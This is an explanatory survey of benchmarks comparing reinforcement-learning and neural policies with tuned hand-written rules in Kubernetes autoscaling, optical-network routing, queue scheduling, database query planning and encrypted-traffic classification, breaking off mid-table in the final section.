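Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications on groups of servers. It can run several identical copies of an application, called replicas, which share the incoming requests. Too many replicas waste money, and too few make the application slow. In its documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the project gives this rule for the number of replicas:

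$$n_{\text{new}}=\left\lceil n\times\frac{u}{u^*}\right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the current number of replicas, $u$ is their average processor utilization, $u^*$ is a target that the operator sets, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose two replicas run at 92% with a target of 70%. Then $2\times 92/70=2.63$, which rounds up to three, so a third replica is added. If the work divides evenly, utilization falls to about 61%, and the formula gives 2.63 again before rounding, so the number of replicas stays at three.

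The software repeats this calculation every 15 seconds. By default it does nothing if utilization is within 10% of the target. It removes replicas only down to the highest number it calculated in the last five minutes, which keeps it from shrinking the application between bursts of traffic.

### Six learning algorithms and one rule

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the rule with six standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, DQN, A2C, SAC, TD3 and DDPG) on a simulator-based benchmark called RLScale-Bench. Every 15 simulated seconds, a learned policy receives six measurements, including utilization, request rate and response time. It can then add or remove up to two replicas, keeping the total between one and ten. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each replica and 1 for a violation, which is a step where the 95th-percentile response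 time exceeds 500 milliseconds or there are too many errors.

All six algorithms trained on a single workload, in which the request rate wanders at random between 30 and 250 per minute. Zhang and colleagues trained five copies of each policy with different random seeds. They then ran every copy on the training workload and on five others, without retraining. The table compares the rule, with a 70% target, with two of the better learned policies:

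| Workload | Requests per minute | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC | PPO's extra cost | SAC's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable (training) | 30–250 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Constant | about 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 50–200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Ramp | 50 rising to 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Bursty | 50–300 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
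| Sudden spike | 80, then 240, then 80 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and cost 24% more. On constant traffic neither had any violations, so PPO's extra replicas brought no benefit. Part of the extra cost comes from the reward. It penalizes one violation as much as running 100 replicas for a step, so a policy trained on it should keep spare replicas.

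TD3 and DDPG did far worse than the rule on every workload except constant traffic. All five copies of DDPG ended up running a single replica whatever the load. Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch in the actions. These algorithms output a continuous number, which the benchmark converts to one of five whole-number changes, so most small adjustments to the network don't affect the reward. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because SAC also outputs a continuous number and had the fewest violations on bursty traffic.

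### Claims that the table contradicts

The paper's abstract reports that the rule does worse than the best learned policies on both bursty traffic and sudden spikes. In the table, however, the rule had fewer violations on spikes, with 15.0 against 18.9 for SAC, the best learned policy. SAC's five copies had a standard deviation of 24.6, so chance could explain the difference, but these figures don't support an advantage for learning. The text also describes SAC as weak on the ramp workload, where it had no violations.

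Another claim, that the rule was cheapest on all six workloads, fails on constant traffic, where DDPG's single replica cost half as much and averaged only 0.9 violations. The rule kept two replicas because it rounds up. In the simulator, 100 requests per minute put one replica at 75% utilization, and $75/70=1.07$ rounds up to two replicas. Utilization then falls to 40%, but $2\times 40/70=1.14$ also rounds up to two, so the rule never removes the second replica.

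The violation counts are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define a count as the number of steps with a violation, and an evaluation lasts 240 steps, yet DDPG's count on the ramp is 988.6. The counts must therefore measure something else, and 13.7 should not be read as 13.7 steps out of 240. The costs have a similar problem. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, a single replica would cost $2.40 over an evaluation, but the table lists $0.0011. Comparisons between policies still make sense if every policy was scored the same way, and the relative costs do match the average numbers of replicas.

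### Does the rule avoid overfitting?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule performs well because it "simply does not overfit", having never trained on any workload. The results only partly support this. When the traffic changed from the training workload to the bursty one, violations rose from 10.8 to 30.0 under the rule and from 12.6 to 13.7 under PPO. PPO was already slightly behind the rule on the training workload, so its mediocre results elsewhere are weak evidence that it failed to generalise.

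The new workloads were also not very different from the training workloads. Only the bursty one exceeded 250 requests per minute, the top of the training range. The others had familiar request rates in a new order.

Calibration also gave the rule some help. Zhang and colleagues set the simulator's processor model so that the rule would add replicas at about 100 requests per minute per replica. The rule's target therefore suited the simulated application from the start, whereas the learned policies had to find a suitable level by trial and error. A 70% target would work much worse for an application that slows down at 50% utilization.

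The choice of target can matter more than the choice between a rule and a learned policy. In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) ran the rule on a real two-machine cluster with a demonstration web shop and a recorded pattern of Wikipedia traffic. With a 50% target, 1.00% of requests took longer than 500 milliseconds, compared with 4.71% at an 80% target. Lowering the target therefore cut slow requests by a factor of nearly five, while PPO's advantage over the rule on bursty traffic was a factor of about two. However, the lower target also used more replicas, and the test covered only one application and one workload.

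Zhang and colleagues describe 70% as the production default, although the Kubernetes reference manual gives 80%. They tested no other target, so the benchmark does not show whether PPO beats a rule that costs the same. A rule with a target of about 56% would run roughly 24% more replicas than the 70% rule, which would match PPO's extra cost on bursty traffic. Their formula also omits the five-minute look-back. Including it would probably raise the rule's cost but reduce its violations when bursts come close together.

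The learned policies were also at a disadvantage because each trained for only 50,000 steps, or about 208 simulated hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the results. The simulator draws on measurements from a real cluster but may miss server failures, network delays under load and competition from other applications. A learned policy might handle these better or worse than the rule.

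### Five optical-network policies meet a tuned rule

An optical network sends data as light at many frequencies. Software divides the spectrum of each fibre into slots. For each new connection, it must find a path and a block of adjacent slots that is free on every link of that path. If no such block exists, the network refuses the connection. Researchers compare policies by blocking probability, the share of connections refused.

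The standard rule lists the $K$ shortest paths between two points, takes the first one with room, and uses the lowest block of slots that fits. An engineer has to choose $K$ and decide whether "shortest" means the fewest kilometres or the fewest links. Counting links often works better because a connection occupies slots on every link it crosses. A connection that needs four slots on each link takes up eight on a two-link path and twelve on a three-link path, even if the three-link path is shorter in kilometres.

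Doherty, Matzner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Optical Networks*, surveyed 97 papers on learned policies for this kind of problem and recreated the simulated networks and traffic of five influential ones. They first ran the rule with five paths ordered by kilometres, as the original papers had, and got matching results. They then ordered the paths by number of links and raised $K$ to 50. For the learned policies they used the published figures and did not retrain anything. These are some of the blocking probabilities:

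| Learned policy | Network | Learned policy, as published | Rule: 5 paths by km | Rule: 5 paths by links | Rule: 50 paths by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRMSA | NSFNET | 4.00% | 5.00% | 2.93% | 2.33% |
| Reward-RMSA | NSFNET | 1.80% | 2.68% | 0.95% | 0.47% |
| GCN-RMSA | USNET | 2.20% | 2.79% | 1.53% | 0.23% |
| MaskRSA | JPN48 | 1.60% | 5.40% | 2.00% | 0.18% |
| PtrNet-RSA, 40 slots | USNET | 2.20% | 5.40% | 3.16% | 1.25% |
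| PtrNet-RSA, 80 slots | USNET | 0.52% | 2.46% | 1.42% | 0.61% |

Each row uses the heaviest traffic tested for that policy and network, except the last, which uses a moderate load. All six learned results beat the rule in its original form, so the reported gains over that version were real. On NSFNET, a 14-node network, reordering the same five paths was enough to reverse the result. On JPN48, with 48 nodes, reversing it also required giving the rule more paths. Some of the learned policies choose from a fixed list of paths, so a longer or reordered list might have helped them too.

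Doherty and colleagues' full results cover 71 combinations of policy, network and traffic load. The rule with 50 paths had lower blocking in 65 of them. The six exceptions are all for PtrNet-RSA on the 80-slot version of USNET. They suggest that these could be chance, because the published figures lie within one standard deviation of the rule's, but at two of the six loads the gap is more than one and a half. PtrNet-RSA builds each path node by node instead of picking from a list, which may be a real advantage on that network.

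Recreating the settings also exposed a hidden difference in the traffic. The program behind DeepRMSA draws the duration of each connection at random and redraws any value above twice the mean. For the exponential distribution it uses, this lowers the average duration to

$$\frac{1-3e^{-2}}{1-e^{-2}}\approx 0.69$$

of its stated value, so the network carries 31% less traffic than the paper reports. Reward-RMSA and GCN-RMSA use the same program. Anyone who tested a rule at the stated load would have given it a harder problem than the learned policies had faced.

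These comparisons test the learned policies' claimed average gain under familiar conditions. The policies' figures come from the settings in their own papers, so they give no evidence about how the policies handle an unfamiliar network.

### A learned policy that beats the tuned rule

Doherty and colleagues estimated that most of the recreated networks could carry 19–36% more traffic than with the tuned rule, at the same blocking probability, if software could rearrange existing connections. Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026), in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation*, later trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on the same five settings. The transformer achieved part of this gain, supporting up to 13% more traffic than the tuned rule, although in several cases the two were almost level.

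On two larger networks, with 100 and 143 nodes, the transformer supported about 4% and 3% more traffic than the best rule. The researchers chose that rule by comparing two versions with up to 100 paths each. On the 100-node network, the version that favours the lowest free slots refused 0.72% of connections, compared with 3.53% for the version that favours the shortest path. The transformer's advantage would have looked far larger if they had compared it only with the second version.

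Training took 32 to 100 million steps per network, at least 640 times as many as in RLScale-Bench. Each policy trained at one traffic load, but on the two larger networks it outperformed the rule across a range of loads, so it coped with a mild change in conditions. But the researchers trained a separate policy for every setting and did not test any policy on a network it had not trained on.

### Queues and the shape of a good rule

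Many computing problems come down to deciding which queue to serve next. In the benchmark *QGym* (2024), unmodified PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, let the queues grow without limit in every setting. It improved greatly once the researchers added a principle from classical rules, that a server should never sit idle while it has work. Even then, it beat the rules mainly on small examples and did worse on larger ones, such as a model of a hospital.

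Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2025), in *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems*, built more of the rule into their network. The network copies only the general shape that many good rules share, whereas NSMA, the video policy, takes in a rule's decision at every step.

One of those rules is MaxWeight. At each step, a server can work on one of several queues. Queue $k$ holds $q_k$ packets, and the server can currently send $y_k$ packets from it. MaxWeight serves the queue with the largest product $q_k y_k$. If queue 1 holds 6 packets and can send 1, and queue 2 holds 4 and can send 2, the products are 6 and 8, so the server works on queue 2. If queue 2 then grows and nothing else changes, the server still chooses queue 2. Wigmore and colleagues call a policy switch-type if it always keeps its choice when the chosen queue gets longer or its link gets faster and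 nothing else changes.

MaxWeight can keep the queues stable whenever any policy can, without knowing how fast packets arrive. It does not necessarily keep them as short as possible, so a learned policy may be able to shorten them.

### How the switch-type network works

An ordinary policy network takes in the state of all the queues together and can learn any pattern, including a tendency to ignore a queue because it has become long. The switch-type network gives each queue its own score, using the same function $f$ for all of them, and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. If $f$ can never fall as a queue gets longer, then lengthening queue $i$ can only raise the probability of serving it. The design ensures this in every layer:

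$$z^{(l)}=\sigma_N\!\left(e^{W^{(l)}}z^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $z^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, and $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Exponentiating each weight makes it positive, so a larger input never produces a smaller output. The function $\sigma_N$ is a ReLU capped at $N$. Without the cap, positive weights could produce only curves that bend upwards.

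The switch-type network's score can never fall as a queue grows, whatever the input, even at queue lengths that never occurred in training. An ordinary ReLU network follows a straight line outside its training range, so its score may fall as a queue grows if that line slopes downward.

The score has an upper limit, though, so it stops rising once a queue is long enough. Two extremely long queues then get the same score even if one is much longer, whereas MaxWeight would still distinguish between them. The design therefore lacks MaxWeight's guarantee of keeping queues under control.

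### Results on 95 unseen networks

Wigmore and colleagues generated 100 random queueing networks with different arrival and service rates. They trained one switch-type neural network and one ordinary neural network on five of these, using PPO for 10 million steps, and tested both on the other 95. Both also received the rates as inputs. The researchers repeated the experiment for a routing problem in which each arriving packet joins one of eight queues. The rule there is to join the shortest queue.

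The table gives average cost relative to the rule, so values below 1 are better than the rule:

| Problem | Networks | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, without outliers | Switch-type network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 5 training | 6.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Scheduling | 95 unseen | 33.7 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Routing | 5 training | 0.57 | – | 0.55 |
| Routing | 95 unseen | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

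An outlier is a queueing network on which the policy's cost was more than five times the rule's, usually because the queues kept growing. In scheduling, the ordinary neural network had outliers on 19 of the 95 unseen queueing networks and one of the five training networks, or 20% of each, so the outliers may reflect poor training as much as unfamiliar inputs. The failure to generalise is clearer when the outliers are excluded. The ordinary neural network was then 9% better than MaxWeight on the training networks and 20% worse on the unseen ones, while the switch-type neural network was 14% better on the training networks and 13% better on the unseen ones.

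Much of the switch-type policy's performance came from its built-in shape. In separate tests on single routing networks, the policy was already good before training and improved only slightly. It also differs from an ordinary network in applying one function to every queue. Five training networks with four queues each give that function 20 queues to learn from, while the ordinary network has only five combinations of queues. Wigmore and colleagues did not test a shared function without the fixed shape, so either feature could explain the better generalisation.

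All 100 networks came from the same random procedure, so the unseen ones were new samples from the same range as the training networks. The researchers also discarded any network on which the rule's average cost exceeded 200, so the rule could not fail badly in the test. The results come from one training run of each design per problem. In routing, the rule was also a weak baseline, because joining the shortest queue ignores server speed, which both learned policies had access to. A rule that divided queue length by server speed would have been a fairer test of the 37% gain on unseen networks.

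## Benchmarks of database query planning

Scaling and queueing rules react to measurements such as utilization or queue length. A database usually has to commit to a plan before a query runs, so even its hand-written rules depend on predictions.

### How a database chooses a plan

A query describes the rows a user wants without specifying how to find them. If a query combines five tables, the database can join them one at a time in 120 different orders. With three possible methods for each of the four joins, that makes 9,720 plans. They all return the same rows, but a bad plan can take orders of magnitude longer than the best one. The planner compares candidate plans and chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost.

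To estimate a plan's cost, the planner first predicts a row count, called a cardinality estimate, for each step. A cost model then converts the row counts into an expected cost for reading, comparing and moving data. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, uses hand-written cost formulas and estimates cardinality from statistics on each column, mainly its most common values and a histogram of the rest.

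Single-column statistics don't record how columns relate to one another. Traditional estimators therefore usually assume that conditions are independent and multiply their shares. For a table of $N$ rows, where a share $s_1$ meets one condition and a share $s_2$ meets another, the estimate is

$$\hat C=N\,s_1\,s_2$$

In an invented table of one million customers, 2% live in France and 1% live in Lyon. A query for customers in both France and Lyon gets an estimate of $1{,}000{,}000\times0.02\times0.01=200$ rows. But everyone in Lyon lives in France, so the true number is 10,000.

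The error matters when the planner chooses how to find these customers' orders. Suppose the database can look up each customer's orders in an index, at 1 millisecond per customer, or read the whole table of orders in 3 seconds. The planner chooses the lookups because they would take only 0.2 seconds for the estimated 200 customers, but they take 10 seconds for the actual 10,000.

Researchers measure such mistakes by Q-error. For an estimate $e$ and a true value $t$,

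$$\text{Q-error}=\max\left(\frac{e}{t},\frac{t}{e}\right)$$

A perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1. The estimate of 200 has a Q-error of 50, as would an estimate of 500,000. Errors can multiply from step to step. If two later joins each add another 50-fold underestimate, the final estimate is 125,000 times too low.

Neural networks can replace different parts of this process. Some estimate cardinalities, some predict the cost of a whole plan, and some build the plan.

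### Learned estimators and untuned rules

*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2021) compared five learned estimators with nine traditional ones on four real tables of 49,000 to 11.6 million rows. The learned estimators were more accurate when the data did not change, but most took 10 to 1,000 times as long to train and run as the methods in existing databases.

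The learned estimators could not keep up with quickly changing data and made large errors. An outdated model has to stay in use while its replacement trains, and frequent updates may leave too little time to train a good one.

Most of the learned estimators also broke simple logical rules. Monotonicity, for example, requires that the estimate for customers aged 30–40 never exceed the estimate for those aged 30–50, because narrowing a condition can't increase the number of matching rows. A histogram satisfies this rule automatically because it adds up counts. Nothing in an ordinary neural network enforces it, although the positive weights in the switch-type network for queues guarantee a similar property.

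The accuracy gap may have been smaller than many studies suggested. Rashedi and Moerkotte (2025), in *The Accuracy of Cardinality Estimators*, found that many comparisons neither described nor tuned the settings of the traditional estimators, a problem that also affected the optical-network studies. They tested 16 estimators on tables of map coordinates, with queries that count the points in a rectangle. PostgreSQL's default statistics target is 100 entries per column. For one table of 48,314 points, they also tried 722. These are the Q-errors for rectangles containing more than 2% of the points:

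| Estimator | Type | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, default | Traditional | 69.30 | about 1,500 |
| PostgreSQL, 722 entries | Traditional | 1.77 | 11.12 |
| QTS-2 | Traditional, for map data | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| EXGB | Learned, decision trees | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| DeepDB | Learned | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| MSCN | Learned, neural network | 3.34 | 177.54 |
| Naru | Learned, neural network | 3.53 | 23.28 |

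The adjusted PostgreSQL was more accurate than both neural networks. It still assumes the two coordinates are independent, so most of the default version's error on these queries came from having too few statistics. QTS-2 and EXGB are Rashedi and Moerkotte's own improved versions of older methods, and EXGB uses two traditional estimates as inputs.

Naru also became impractical to train on three of the five main tables, even with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, because it learns a separate list of numbers for every distinct value in a large column. Earlier benchmarks could not have revealed this problem, since their columns had at most a few thousand distinct values and map data can have millions. These results cover only two-column map data that does not change, so they don't overturn the 2021 findings for tables in general.

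### Accurate costs and slower plans

Database users care how fast the chosen plan runs, and better cost predictions do not always lead to a faster plan. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned cost models with PostgreSQL's hand-written one on three decisions: the order of joins, how to read each table, and which method to use for each operation, such as a join.

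On a database of IMDb films, all seven learned models predicted costs more accurately than PostgreSQL, judged by median Q-error. But when the models chose join orders for the standard JOB-Light queries, none of them beat PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL's plans took 510 seconds in total, compared with 832 seconds for the worst learned model's plans. PostgreSQL's traditional model often did better on the other decisions too.

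This is partly because a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted running time. Suppose a query has 200 possible plans. A model predicts the running times of 199 of them perfectly, and the fastest of these takes 10 seconds. It predicts 5 seconds for the remaining plan, which actually takes 100. The planner picks that plan, even though the model's median Q-error is 1, the best possible score. Heinrich and colleagues found that existing models did well at the median but made large errors on a minority of plans.

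The training data make such errors more likely. Researchers usually collect the data by running queries with plans that a traditional planner chose, so most examples are good plans. In use, the model also has to score bad plans, which are out of distribution. It can therefore receive unfamiliar inputs during the search for the best plan, even when the database and the query are familiar.

Time limits during data collection add another bias. A nested-loop join scans one table for each row of another, which is fast for small inputs but can be extremely slow for large ones. If researchers stop slow runs and discard them, the training data contain only the cases where nested loops worked well, and a model cannot learn from them that nested loops can be extremely slow.

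A hand-written cost model can be very inaccurate and still rank plans well. If it overestimated every plan's cost by a factor of 1,000, its Q-error would be 1,000, but the lowest-cost plan would still rank first. Heinrich and colleagues recommend continuing to use the expert knowledge built into traditional models, and found that giving those models' estimates to a learned model as inputs helped considerably.

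### Queries that defeat both kinds of planner

Standard benchmarks may also be too easy. *JOB-COMPLEX* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts 30 queries from JOB, a standard benchmark on the film database, to include features common in real use. The new queries join tables on text columns, or on columns that the database has not marked as linked. Some compare two columns of the same table, for example to check that a start date comes before an end date. Planners typically have no statistics on how such columns relate.

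The researchers ran about 200 plans for each query to find a fast one to compare against. They then divided the total running time of each planner's choices by the total for the best plans:

| Benchmark | Queries | Best plans | PostgreSQL's plans | PostgreSQL's ratio | Zero-Shot's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOB-Light | 70 | 2,360 s | 2,796 s | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| JOB | 113 | 157 s | 312 s | 1.99 | 2.39 |
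| JOB-Complex | 30 | 53 s | 594 s | 11.13 | 9.68 |

Zero-Shot, a neural network trained on 19 databases, is designed to work on databases it has not seen. On JOB-Complex, its plans took almost ten times as long as the best ones, and PostgreSQL's took more than eleven times as long. The difference between the two is about 77 seconds over the whole benchmark, which one or two slow queries could account for. The plans from the best learned models, including T3 and FlatVector, took about eight times as long as the best ones. T3 and FlatVector use decision trees instead of neural networks.

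Zero-Shot's prediction accuracy gave no warning of this. Its median Q-error for cost was 1.58 on JOB and 1.60 on JOB-Complex, while its ratio to the best plans rose from 2.39 to 9.68. PostgreSQL's median Q-error on JOB was 1,016, yet its plans took only twice as long as the best. (PostgreSQL expresses cost in abstract units, so part of its Q-error may come from the conversion to seconds.)

Wehrstein and colleagues doubt that cardinality errors explain the whole problem, because PostgreSQL's errors at the last step of each plan were about as large on JOB as on JOB-Complex. They suspect that the cost models handle complicated queries badly. But errors at the last step are a poor measure of errors at earlier joins, where a bad estimate may already have led to a slow plan.

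The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the queries' unfamiliarity from the effect of their difficulty. That would require testing a version of Zero-Shot trained on similar text joins. PostgreSQL's results show that the queries are difficult even for a planner that doesn't learn from training data.

### Query templates missing from training

Other researchers have tested planners on queries whose form is new. In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied planners that learn by reinforcement learning, with a plan's running time as the reward. They kept every query template in the test set out of the training set. A template has a fixed structure but changeable values, so splitting queries at random can put near-copies in both sets.

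RELOAD is an addition to existing learned planners. During training, it replays pieces of past plans, favouring recent ones and those whose running time the planner predicted badly. It also chooses the planner's starting parameters by training on several groups of similar queries. The table shows the total running time of its plans, divided by PostgreSQL's, when added to a planner called Balsa:

| Benchmark | Training queries | New templates |
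|---|---|---|
| JOB | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| TPC-DS | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Star Schema Benchmark | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On JOB, the planner kept its full advantage over PostgreSQL on new templates. On TPC-DS, a benchmark of business queries, its 27% advantage became a 2% disadvantage on new templates, and the four rival planners, Bao, LOGER, Balsa and LIMAO, never matched PostgreSQL. Lee and colleagues put the five most complex templates in the TPC-DS test set, so the weaker results may reflect harder queries as well as unfamiliar ones.

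A good total time can hide many slow queries. Balsa without RELOAD matched PostgreSQL's total time on the new JOB templates after 5.3 hours of training, but in a separate count it did not beat PostgreSQL on 15 of the 26 queries. Lee and colleagues also counted queries that were always slower than under PostgreSQL, or that became faster during training and then slowed down again. RELOAD reduced this number from 16 to 9, still about a third of the test queries, while Bao had 22.

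### What a stale model costs

A database's contents can change even when its queries do not. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, studied how to run a learned cardinality estimator when this happens. Their main experiment used MSCN, an estimator that learned from earlier queries and their row counts. A PostgreSQL database started with 60 days of sales and stock records, and updates gradually replaced them with the next 60 days' records while 3,000 queries ran in six batches.

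SWatcher+ keeps exact, up-to-date counts for a few conditions where a wrong estimate has led to a noticeably worse plan. It uses these counts to correct the model's estimates immediately, without waiting for retraining. It also remembers how far off recent join estimates were and adjusts later ones by the same factor. For one query template, the times in seconds were:

| Strategy | Running the queries | Retraining and other overhead | Total |
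|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 1,088 | 5 | 1,093 |
| Retrain after every 10 days of updates | 1,014 | 178 | 1,192 |
| Retrain once | 1,035 | 44 | 1,079 |
| SWatcher+ | 986 | 31 | 1,017 |
| Exact counts, at no cost | 985 | 0 | 985 |

By the last batch, none of the original sales and stock records remained. Even so, queries planned with the outdated model took only about 10% longer overall than those planned with exact counts for single-table conditions. Most queries ran equally fast either way, and only about a tenth could have run noticeably faster with exact counts. Frequent retraining saved 73 seconds of query time but took 172 seconds. SWatcher+ beat periodic retraining on 14 of 16 templates, even though the researchers picked the best retraining interval afterwards.

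In three templates, exact counts made the queries slower overall. Between 16% and 33% of the queries in each ran at least 50 milliseconds slower. PostgreSQL still had to estimate the joins, and an error in a join estimate can cancel an error in a table's row estimate. If the planner underestimates a table's matching rows by a factor of ten and overestimates the next join by a factor of ten, the final estimate is correct. Fixing only the first error makes the final estimate ten times too high.

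Rashedi and Moerkotte argue that such cases reveal faults elsewhere in the planner and do not justify choosing a less accurate estimator. They still favour Q-error as a measure because limiting the Q-errors in a query also limits how bad its plan can be. This makes sense for judging an estimator by itself, but an operator who replaces only the estimator may still get slower queries.

Liu and colleagues compare ways of maintaining learned estimators. Their strategy without retraining uses an outdated neural network rather than PostgreSQL's own estimator. The experiment therefore shows how much worse an outdated model performs than an updated one, but not whether PostgreSQL's estimates would have been better.

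### Correcting a traditional estimate

Traditional estimates can be wrong by enormous factors. Wang (2025), in *TiCard*, measured the error in the estimates of TiDB, a commercial database, for 1,189 steps in the plans of 53 test queries. The median Q-error was 1.003, which is almost perfect. But one estimate in eight was off by a factor of more than 100, and the 99th-percentile Q-error was 37,974.

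TiCard keeps the database's estimate $E$ and learns a correction $y$:

$$\hat C=(1+E)\,e^{y}-1$$

If $y=0$, the estimate stays as it was. In the earlier example, a correction of about 3.9 would raise the estimate for Lyon from 200 to about 10,000. A model that replaces the traditional estimate predicts $\hat C$ directly. Wang tested both approaches with the same inputs, using decision trees and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on many small tables:

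| Method | Median Q-error | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiDB's own estimates | 1.003 | 312.85 | 37,974 |
| Decision trees, replacing | 1.296 | 16.82 | 1,736 |
| Decision trees, correcting | 1.316 | 13.69 | 3,812 |
| TabPFN, replacing | 1.038 | 16.64 | 2,281 |
| TabPFN, correcting | 1.041 | 13.82 | 3,417 |

Correction gave the better 90th percentile with both models, but replacement gave the better 99th. A likely reason is that a corrected estimate starts from the traditional one. If the traditional estimate is wrong by a factor of 38,000, a tenfold correction in the right direction still leaves the corrected estimate wrong by a factor of 3,800.

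Correction lets engineers limit how much error the learned part adds on an unfamiliar query. Wang proposes restricting the correction factor $e^y$ to a fixed range. With a range of 0.1 to 10, the learned part can make the traditional estimate at most about ten times worse, whatever the input. A model that replaces the estimate has no such limit unless someone adds one. The restriction also blocks large corrections that are right. For example, the Lyon estimate could rise only to about 2,000, which is still five times too low.

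Engineers can also apply corrections only to joins, where TiDB's errors were largest among the main types of step. This kept the median at 1.008 and lowered the 90th percentile to 70.54. Another safeguard is to enforce logical limits, such as never estimating that a filter will return more rows than it receives.

The test queries came from the same two benchmarks as the training queries, so these figures are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar databases. Wang, who works for the company that makes TiDB, did not run any plans based on the corrected estimates. Those plans may not all be faster, since more accurate estimates slowed some queries down in the SWatcher+ results.

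### Changing a plan while it runs

Some databases can revise a query's plan while the query is running. Spark SQL, which runs large queries across many machines, divides a query into stages and counts the rows after each one. Its built-in rules can then switch the join method for later stages, but they can't change the order of the joins. *LQRS* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a policy trained by reinforcement learning that can reorder the remaining joins using these exact counts. In one query, the first table turned out to contain a single matching row. LQRS moved it forward in the join order, and the query took 15 seconds instead of 34.

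To test how well LQRS copes with changed data, He and colleagues trained it on films released up to 1950, less than 10% of the IMDb data, or up to 1980, about 30%, and then ran it on the full database. It outperformed Spark SQL except when trained on the oldest data with a small set of difficult queries. In these tests and others with a new set of queries, its performance dropped by as much as 34.9%, compared with at most 10.8% for Lero, a learned planner that fixes the plan in advance. The researchers suggest that LQRS often needed an action it had rarely tried in training.

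Lero had a different problem, which was slow planning. On JOB, it took 33,212 seconds in total, compared with 5,821 for Spark SQL and 3,070 for LQRS. About 30,100 seconds of that went on planning, because Lero generates and evaluates many candidate plans for each query. The plans it chose ran about as fast as LQRS's, so measuring execution time alone would have missed the problem.

Feedback of this kind is standard in video streaming, which is one reason neural networks and rules differ more sharply there. BBA's buffer level reflects the effect of every choice, so BBA can lower the bitrate before playback freezes. A traditional planner that fixes its plan in advance gets no such signal if it multiplies the shares for France and Lyon. Its formulas are hand-written, but its estimates depend on statistics and assumptions that real data often violate, so it can fail on the same queries as a learned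 planner.

PostgreSQL is also a less dependable fallback than BBA. When Rotman and colleagues' monitor switched from Pensieve to BBA on an unfamiliar network, BBA was usually the better policy. A similar monitor that switched from Zero-Shot to PostgreSQL on JOB-Complex would have increased the total running time by about 15%. On the new TPC-DS templates, however, switching to PostgreSQL would have helped all four methods that RELOAD was tested against.

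## Audits of training data for encrypted-traffic classifiers

Traffic classifiers identify the application or website behind a connection, which helps operators manage their networks and detect attacks. A database with a poor learned planner can go back to its hand-written one, but encryption has removed much of the information that hand-written traffic rules relied on. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, describe older rules that looked up the port number, which indicates the type of service a packet is for, such as 25 for email. Other rules searched packet contents for signatures, byte patterns typical of one application. TLS, the most widely used encryption protocol on the internet, hides those contents, and most encrypted web traffic shares a single port, 443.

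Operators can still classify encrypted traffic with a rule that reads the server's name, which a TLS connection usually sends in plain text when it opens. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators now rely mainly on this name. A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides it. An observer then has only general packet headers and the order, direction and timing of packets, as *ProtoTab* (2026) explains. Trained classifiers are meant for this situation.

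Most studies compare deep networks with simpler trained models, such as decision trees, rather than with hand-written rules, so they give little evidence about whether a rule would cope better with unfamiliar traffic. They are useful here mainly because they show how far a test score can overstate what a deep network has learned.

### Cues that work in only one dataset

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right label in one dataset but not elsewhere. If a researcher records all video calls on one laptop and all games on another, the laptop's address identifies the application perfectly in that dataset but is useless on other networks.

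Splitting the data carelessly can also create a shortcut. Most web connections use TCP, which numbers every byte so that the receiver can put the data in order. Each connection starts numbering at a random value between 0 and about 4.3 billion, and a packet's sequence number is the number of its first byte.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 connections, each with ten packets of 1,400 bytes. One visit to a news site starts at sequence number 3,100,000,000, and the number rises by 1,400 with each packet. The researcher puts a random 80% of all packets in the training set. A test packet numbered 3,100,005,600 almost certainly has neighbours from its own connection in the training set, since the chance that all nine are missing is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. The chance that any other connection starts within 14,000 of that number is below 1%. A classifier can therefore copy the label of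 the training packet with the closest number, without learning anything about news sites. This method fails on a new connection, because its starting number is random.

### Splitting by packet and by connection

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five published deep networks and their own, Pcap-Encoder. The designers of most of these networks first pretrain them on unlabelled traffic, usually by making them guess hidden bytes, and then train them on labelled examples. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 98%. In the hardest task, each network had to match a single packet to one of 120 websites. These are the accuracies in percent:

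| Network | Packets split at random | Connections kept whole | Connections kept whole, pretrained part fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
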